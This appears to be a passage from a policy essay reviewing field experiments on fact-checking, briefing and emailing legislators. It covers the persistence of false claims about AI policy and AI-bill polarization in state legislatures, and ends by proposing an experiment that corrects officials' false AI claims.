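A correction also has to reach legislators. Staff handle most of the mail in a congressional office, while many state legislators have few or no staff and are more likely to read their own, according to *The Effect of Fact-checking on Elites* (Nyhan and Reifler 2014). Interest groups supply legislators with facts, witnesses and draft bills. Reviewing earlier research in *Legislating while Learning*, Zelizer (2018) writes that lawmakers have far too much information and don't know which of it to trust. In 1971 the Texas House unanimously passed a resolution, written by a member as a prank, that commended Albert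 DeSalvo, the Boston Strangler, for his "unconventional techniques involving population control".

### The threat of a fact-check

Nyhan and Reifler tested whether the fear of exposure makes politicians more careful. Before the November 2012 election, they randomly divided 1,169 legislators into three groups of about 390. The legislators came from nine states where PolitiFact, a fact-checking organisation, had a local partner.

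One group of legislators received three letters between August and October. The letters said that PolitiFact was active in their state, described how a bad rating could hurt a legislator's reputation and chances of re-election, and gave two examples of its worst rating, "pants on fire". A second group received letters saying only that researchers were studying the accuracy of politicians' statements, to test whether knowing this was enough to change their behaviour. A third group received nothing. The warnings seem to have annoyed legislators, as only 21% of those who got them returned an enclosed postcard to acknowledge the letter, compared with 34% of those who got the milder version.

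The second and third groups behaved alike, so Nyhan and Reifler combined them.

| Criticism before the election | Warned legislators | All others |
|---|---|---|
| PolitiFact rated a claim "half true" or worse | 4 (1.0%) | 14 (1.8%) |
| A news article or blog post questioned a claim | 1 (0.3%) | 8 (1.0%) |
| Either | 5 (1.3%) | 22 (2.8%) |

The warnings cut the combined rate by about 55%. But at the rate of the other groups, 11 of the warned legislators would have drawn criticism, so the effect amounts to about six fewer legislators criticized. The reported p-value of 0.028 is one-sided, meaning it counts only differences in the direction the researchers predicted. The more usual two-sided test would give about 0.056, just above the conventional 0.05 threshold. For PolitiFact ratings alone, the difference could easily be due to chance.

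Another problem is that the experiment counted criticism rather than false statements, and nobody checks most false statements. The warned legislators got as much news coverage as the others, which suggests the letters didn't silence them. They may still have made fewer specific claims, which Nyhan and Reifler acknowledge they did not test.

A later team tried a similar treatment on legislators' Twitter posts around Donald Trump's first impeachment trial. The University of Macau (2023), announcing a talk on the study by Siyuan Ma, reports only "limited evidence" that the treatment made the posts more accurate. An impeachment is a hard test because party loyalty probably matters more during one than a fact-checker's opinion. Still, the original result was fragile enough that a weak replication should reduce confidence in it.

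### Fewer false statements, and vaguer ones

The best evidence on reputational damage comes from Italy. In *Fact-Checking Politicians*, Mattozzi, Nocito and Sobbrio (2026) object that the American letters mixed several messages, including that "politicians who lie put their reputations and careers at risk". A legislator might have reacted to any of them. The Italian team instead randomised the fact-checks themselves, working with Pagella Politica, the country's leading fact-checking organisation, for 16 weeks in 2021.

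They followed 55 mid-ranking members of parliament and collected all their statements carried by the main news agencies. Each week for ten weeks, they listed the members who had said something false the week before, drew one at random, and then drew one of that person's false statements. Pagella Politica published its verdict on Monday morning and tagged the politician on Twitter. It also advertised a video of the fact-check in the two postcodes around parliament, so that other members would know someone was checking.

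Before the fact-check, the ten members averaged 0.67 false statements a week. Afterwards they made about 0.38 fewer a week than expected from the comparison group, a fall of 56%, and the effect lasted up to eight weeks.

Some of that fall would have happened anyway, because the draw picked members just after a bad week. Members who were on the same week's list but were not drawn improved too, though by less than half as much. When Mattozzi and colleagues compared only members on the same list, the reduction was 0.27 statements a week, or about 40%. Ten politicians is a small sample, but the result held when they added a pilot and an observational study, which brought the number of fact-checked politicians to 20.

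The number of correct statements did not rise. Fact-checked members talked less overall, and a larger share of their statements were impossible to verify. A fact-checker can test Manish Tewari's remark that Facebook "had to shut down" its chatbots, but not Trump's "whoever wins AI wins", so a politician who replaced statistics about China with slogans about winning would count as a success in the Italian data. Reputational pressure may therefore remove false claims from the race framing while leaving the framing in place.

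The improvement did not spread to other members of a fact-checked politician's party or committee. This fits poorly with the theory behind the American letters, which was that simply reminding legislators about fact-checkers would make them more careful. However, legislators may pay more attention to a personal letter than to an advertisement about a colleague.

Mattozzi and colleagues think politicians fear a second public correction more than the first, because voters or party leaders gradually lose patience. They found a larger response among members who had already received a negative fact-check in the previous year, but only two of the ten members had, so their explanation is little more than a guess.

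Politicians have reason to fear fact-checks. In three studies about abortion, *The Reputational Penalty* (2025) found that fact-checks lowered people's opinion of public figures who had spread false claims, even though opinions on the subject are firmly held. But this penalty depends on reporters checking the claims. In *Why do journalists fact-check?*, Graves, Nyhan and Reifler (2016) tested messages sent to American reporters in 2014. Reminders that fact-checking has high status and fits journalists' values increased fact-checking, while messages about audience demand were somewhat less effective. They also found that newspapers did not fact-check more when PolitiFact had a partner in their state. An organisation that wants false claims about AI checked might therefore do better to appeal to reporters' professional pride than to set an example and hope they follow it.

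### Six emails about AI

Only one of these experiments gave officials messages about AI. In late 2021, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email nearly all American state legislative offices, about 7,300 in total (*Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting*, Schiff and Schiff, 2023). Each office received one of six emails at random, and each email combined one of three kinds of content with one of two emphases.

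| Content | Emphasis on competition | Emphasis on ethics |
|---|---|---|
| Background on the think tank (the comparison group) | Email 1 | Email 2 |
| Expert information, with a fact sheet | Email 3 | Email 4 |
| A story | Email 5: growing competition between the US and China | Email 6: the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error |

All six emails invited the legislator to a webinar that December. The researchers counted an office as engaged if anyone there clicked on a link to the story or fact sheet, registered for the webinar, or attended it. Expert information raised engagement by 28% over the background emails, and stories raised it by 34%, a difference too small to show that either worked better. Offices engaged as much with the ethical emphasis as with the economic one, regardless of the legislator's party.

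These percentages are relative, which can make the effects sound larger than they are. If 100 of every 1,000 offices had responded to the background emails (an invented figure), 128 would have responded to the expert information and 134 to the stories, leaving more than 850 that did not respond in either case.

Engagement measures attention. A legislator might click on a story about China because it is alarming, because it looks wrong, or because a staff member was curious. The experiment did not measure later beliefs, elite discourse, or decisions such as votes.

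The story about competition with China did not do better than the story about a wrongful arrest. This suggests a limit to Samm Sacks's remark that attaching the word "China" to anything in Washington gets it done. However, state legislators oversee local police and don't run foreign policy, so the arrest may have been closer to their work. Members of Congress might respond differently. State legislators might also respond differently today, because the emails went out a year before ChatGPT, when most of them received little email about AI.

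The result is encouraging in one respect for people who write corrections, because a correction can be a story too. Schiff and Schiff advise people on every side of AI policy not to underestimate stories, and Karen Hao's account of her water error is a better story than most fact-checks. But the experiment did not compare true stories with false ones, which could draw just as many clicks.

Schiff and Schiff also found more engagement in states that had not yet passed any law on AI, and in legislatures with more staff and longer sessions. They point out that the legislatures with the least access to information are therefore the hardest to reach.

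### Briefings that changed votes and policies

*How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (Zelizer, 2018) went beyond attention and measured what legislators did. Zelizer worked with a staff member of the Veterans Caucus in one state legislature, which he does not name. The staff member briefed legislators one-to-one on randomly selected bills about veterans, using non-partisan technical research. Zelizer then compared support for those bills with support for the bills that were not selected.

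Legislators were 60% more likely to sign on to a bill as cosponsors after a briefing on it. Most of the briefings were favourable, and Zelizer thinks they worked by reducing uncertainty. Many legislators had apparently held back because they didn't know enough about a bill to risk supporting it.

The closest thing to a correction was the briefing on a drafting flaw in one bill. Legislators who heard about the flaw were less likely to cosponsor the bill and less likely to vote for it. The briefing changed decisions, which is the hardest outcome to show for corrections of claims about AI. But it concerned a single bill, and few people's careers depend on the wording of a veterans bill. Senator Cruz, who has publicly argued for outracing China, would have more to lose by changing his position.

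The briefings also widened disagreement among legislators, since those already inclined to support a bill became more supportive while those inclined against it stayed unconvinced. Information had the largest effect when the person giving it and the recipient had similar views. So a critic of the race framing who briefs a whole committee may mainly persuade members who already doubted it.

Zelizer's dissertation describes two experiments that suggest ways around this. In one, legislators copied the positions of colleagues they trusted, and did so on far more decisions than earlier studies had suggested. A briefing combined with a colleague's cue had more effect than the sum of their separate effects. In the other, group discussion seemed to reduce partisan division over bills. If the same holds for AI, a respected member who has dropped a false claim may persuade colleagues more than another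 outside report would, and briefing a mixed group may work better than holding a series of private meetings.

Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, ran experiments with 2,150 Brazilian municipalities and found that research changed local policy. In one experiment, mayors were willing to pay to learn the results of policy evaluations, and changed their beliefs after learning them. They gave more weight to studies with larger samples, but did not care whether a study came from a rich or a poor country.

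The other experiment took place around a national convention of municipalities. The researchers invited some mayors to a session on sending taxpayers reminder letters, an inexpensive way to collect more tax. Attendees received a printed summary. The information made municipalities 10 percentage points more likely to adopt the letters. Columbia Business School puts the increase among attendees at 33%, measured 15 to 24 months later. If both figures refer to the same comparison, about 30% of the municipalities would have sent reminders anyway, and 40% did so after the session.

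That is an impressive effect for one talk and a leaflet, but reminder letters suit this kind of experiment unusually well. They are simple, they bring in money, and the mayors could learn about them and adopt them without retracting anything, whereas a correction about AI requires an official to give up an existing belief. Anthropic and Nvidia would also both send people to dispute what officials heard in a session on chip exports.

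### When an AI issue acquires a party

Corrections may get harder once the parties take sides on AI. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, studied how this polarization happens, using a survey of state legislators and the histories of AI laws in three states. They emailed 7,355 legislators in December 2021, and only 129 offices (about 2%) answered, so the survey could easily overrepresent people interested in AI.

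Among those who answered, about 65% thought it better to start regulating AI now than to wait, with no clear difference between Democrats and Republicans. When asked to choose between two views, 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans said that AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern, rather than that its benefits were tremendous and its risks easy to handle. The parties were more divided on formal government regulation, which 67% of Democrats and 38% of Republicans favored, and on police use, where 51% of Democrats but only 18% of Republicans thought the risks outweighed the benefits.

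The laws show what brought the division out.

| Law | Main provision | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2019 | Public access to data on tools that assess defendants before trial | Unanimous |
| Illinois, 2019 | Employers must tell applicants, and get consent, when AI reviews interview videos | Both parties |
| Illinois, 2021 | Employers that rely only on AI to choose interviewees must report applicants' race | Some Republicans opposed |
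| Colorado, 2021 | Insurers must test their pricing for discrimination and report on it | Party line |
| Colorado, 2022 | A pause on new facial recognition for police and public schools | Both parties, with some Republicans opposed |

Jacobson and colleagues identify four things that can trigger a partisan response: how people define the problem, what remedy they propose, who argues for it, and which existing policy area the issue falls into. In Idaho, supporters first argued that the tools could be racially biased. Opponents denied this, and one called the bill a "solution in search of a problem". The Republican sponsor then argued for transparency instead, dropped the requirement that tools be free of bias, and won everyone over.

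The American Bail Coalition, a trade group for companies that insure bail, was a leading supporter of the Idaho bill. Courts that trust a risk score may release more people without bail, and those companies would then lose business. The coalition's director helped draft the bill and testified that the tools were "black box technology". The coalition had a clear interest in the bill, but its complaint about secrecy could still be correct. Legislators will often hear corrections about AI from people with a similar interest.

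The Idaho case suggests that a correction for a divided audience can avoid old quarrels about race or the size of government by sticking to how a system works or what a government has published. Who delivers the correction matters too. Republicans ranked private companies much higher than Democrats did as sources to listen to, but both parties were equally willing to hear academics on narrow questions about ethics or about security and competitiveness. Six academics submitted evidence for Colorado's facial recognition bill, and none appeared in the party-line fight over insurance. The bills differed in many other ways, so the academics may not have been the deciding factor.

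Jacobson and colleagues think the opportunity for cooperation has been narrowing as AI companies' lobbying becomes more organised and legislators move from disclosure to stricter rules. Yet Colorado's parties were completely divided in 2021 and less divided in 2022, so delay alone did not make agreement harder there. By 2022, the subject, the remedy and the people arguing for it had changed. The study includes only bills that became law between 2019 and 2022 and does not cover whether legislators accepted corrections.

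The race framing does not fit this account well, because it has lasted without becoming partisan. Both parties use it, so a member of either party who drops it breaks with colleagues as well as opponents. A split between the parties might help its critics to be heard, as the indexing theory predicts. But each party's supporters would then have a reason to judge the criticism by who was making it, so the correction could reach more people but persuade a smaller share of them.

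### Trying a correction on officials

None of these studies tested the correction of a false claim about AI. An experiment that sent legislators letters correcting a claim and then counted how many repeated it would need a very large sample. If 2% of legislators would otherwise repeat a particular falsehood in public during a session, and a correction halved that to 1%, a researcher would need about 2,300 legislators in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The two groups together would include well over half of all state legislators in America. Congress, with 535 members, is too small for such an experiment.

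A more practical experiment would start with people who have already made a false claim, as the Italian researchers did. A team could collect false statements about AI by legislators and officials and randomly assign each one to no correction, a private correction sent to the speaker's office, or a public correction. The team would then record whether each speaker repeated the claim, qualified it, dropped it or replaced it with something vaguer.

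Comparing the private and public corrections would also help explain why the claims persist. If a private note worked as well as a public one, many speakers probably did not know they were wrong. If only the public correction worked, they were more likely responding to protect their reputations. If neither worked, the claim was probably too useful to give up or the speaker did not believe the correction, and the team would have to ask the staff which explanation was right.
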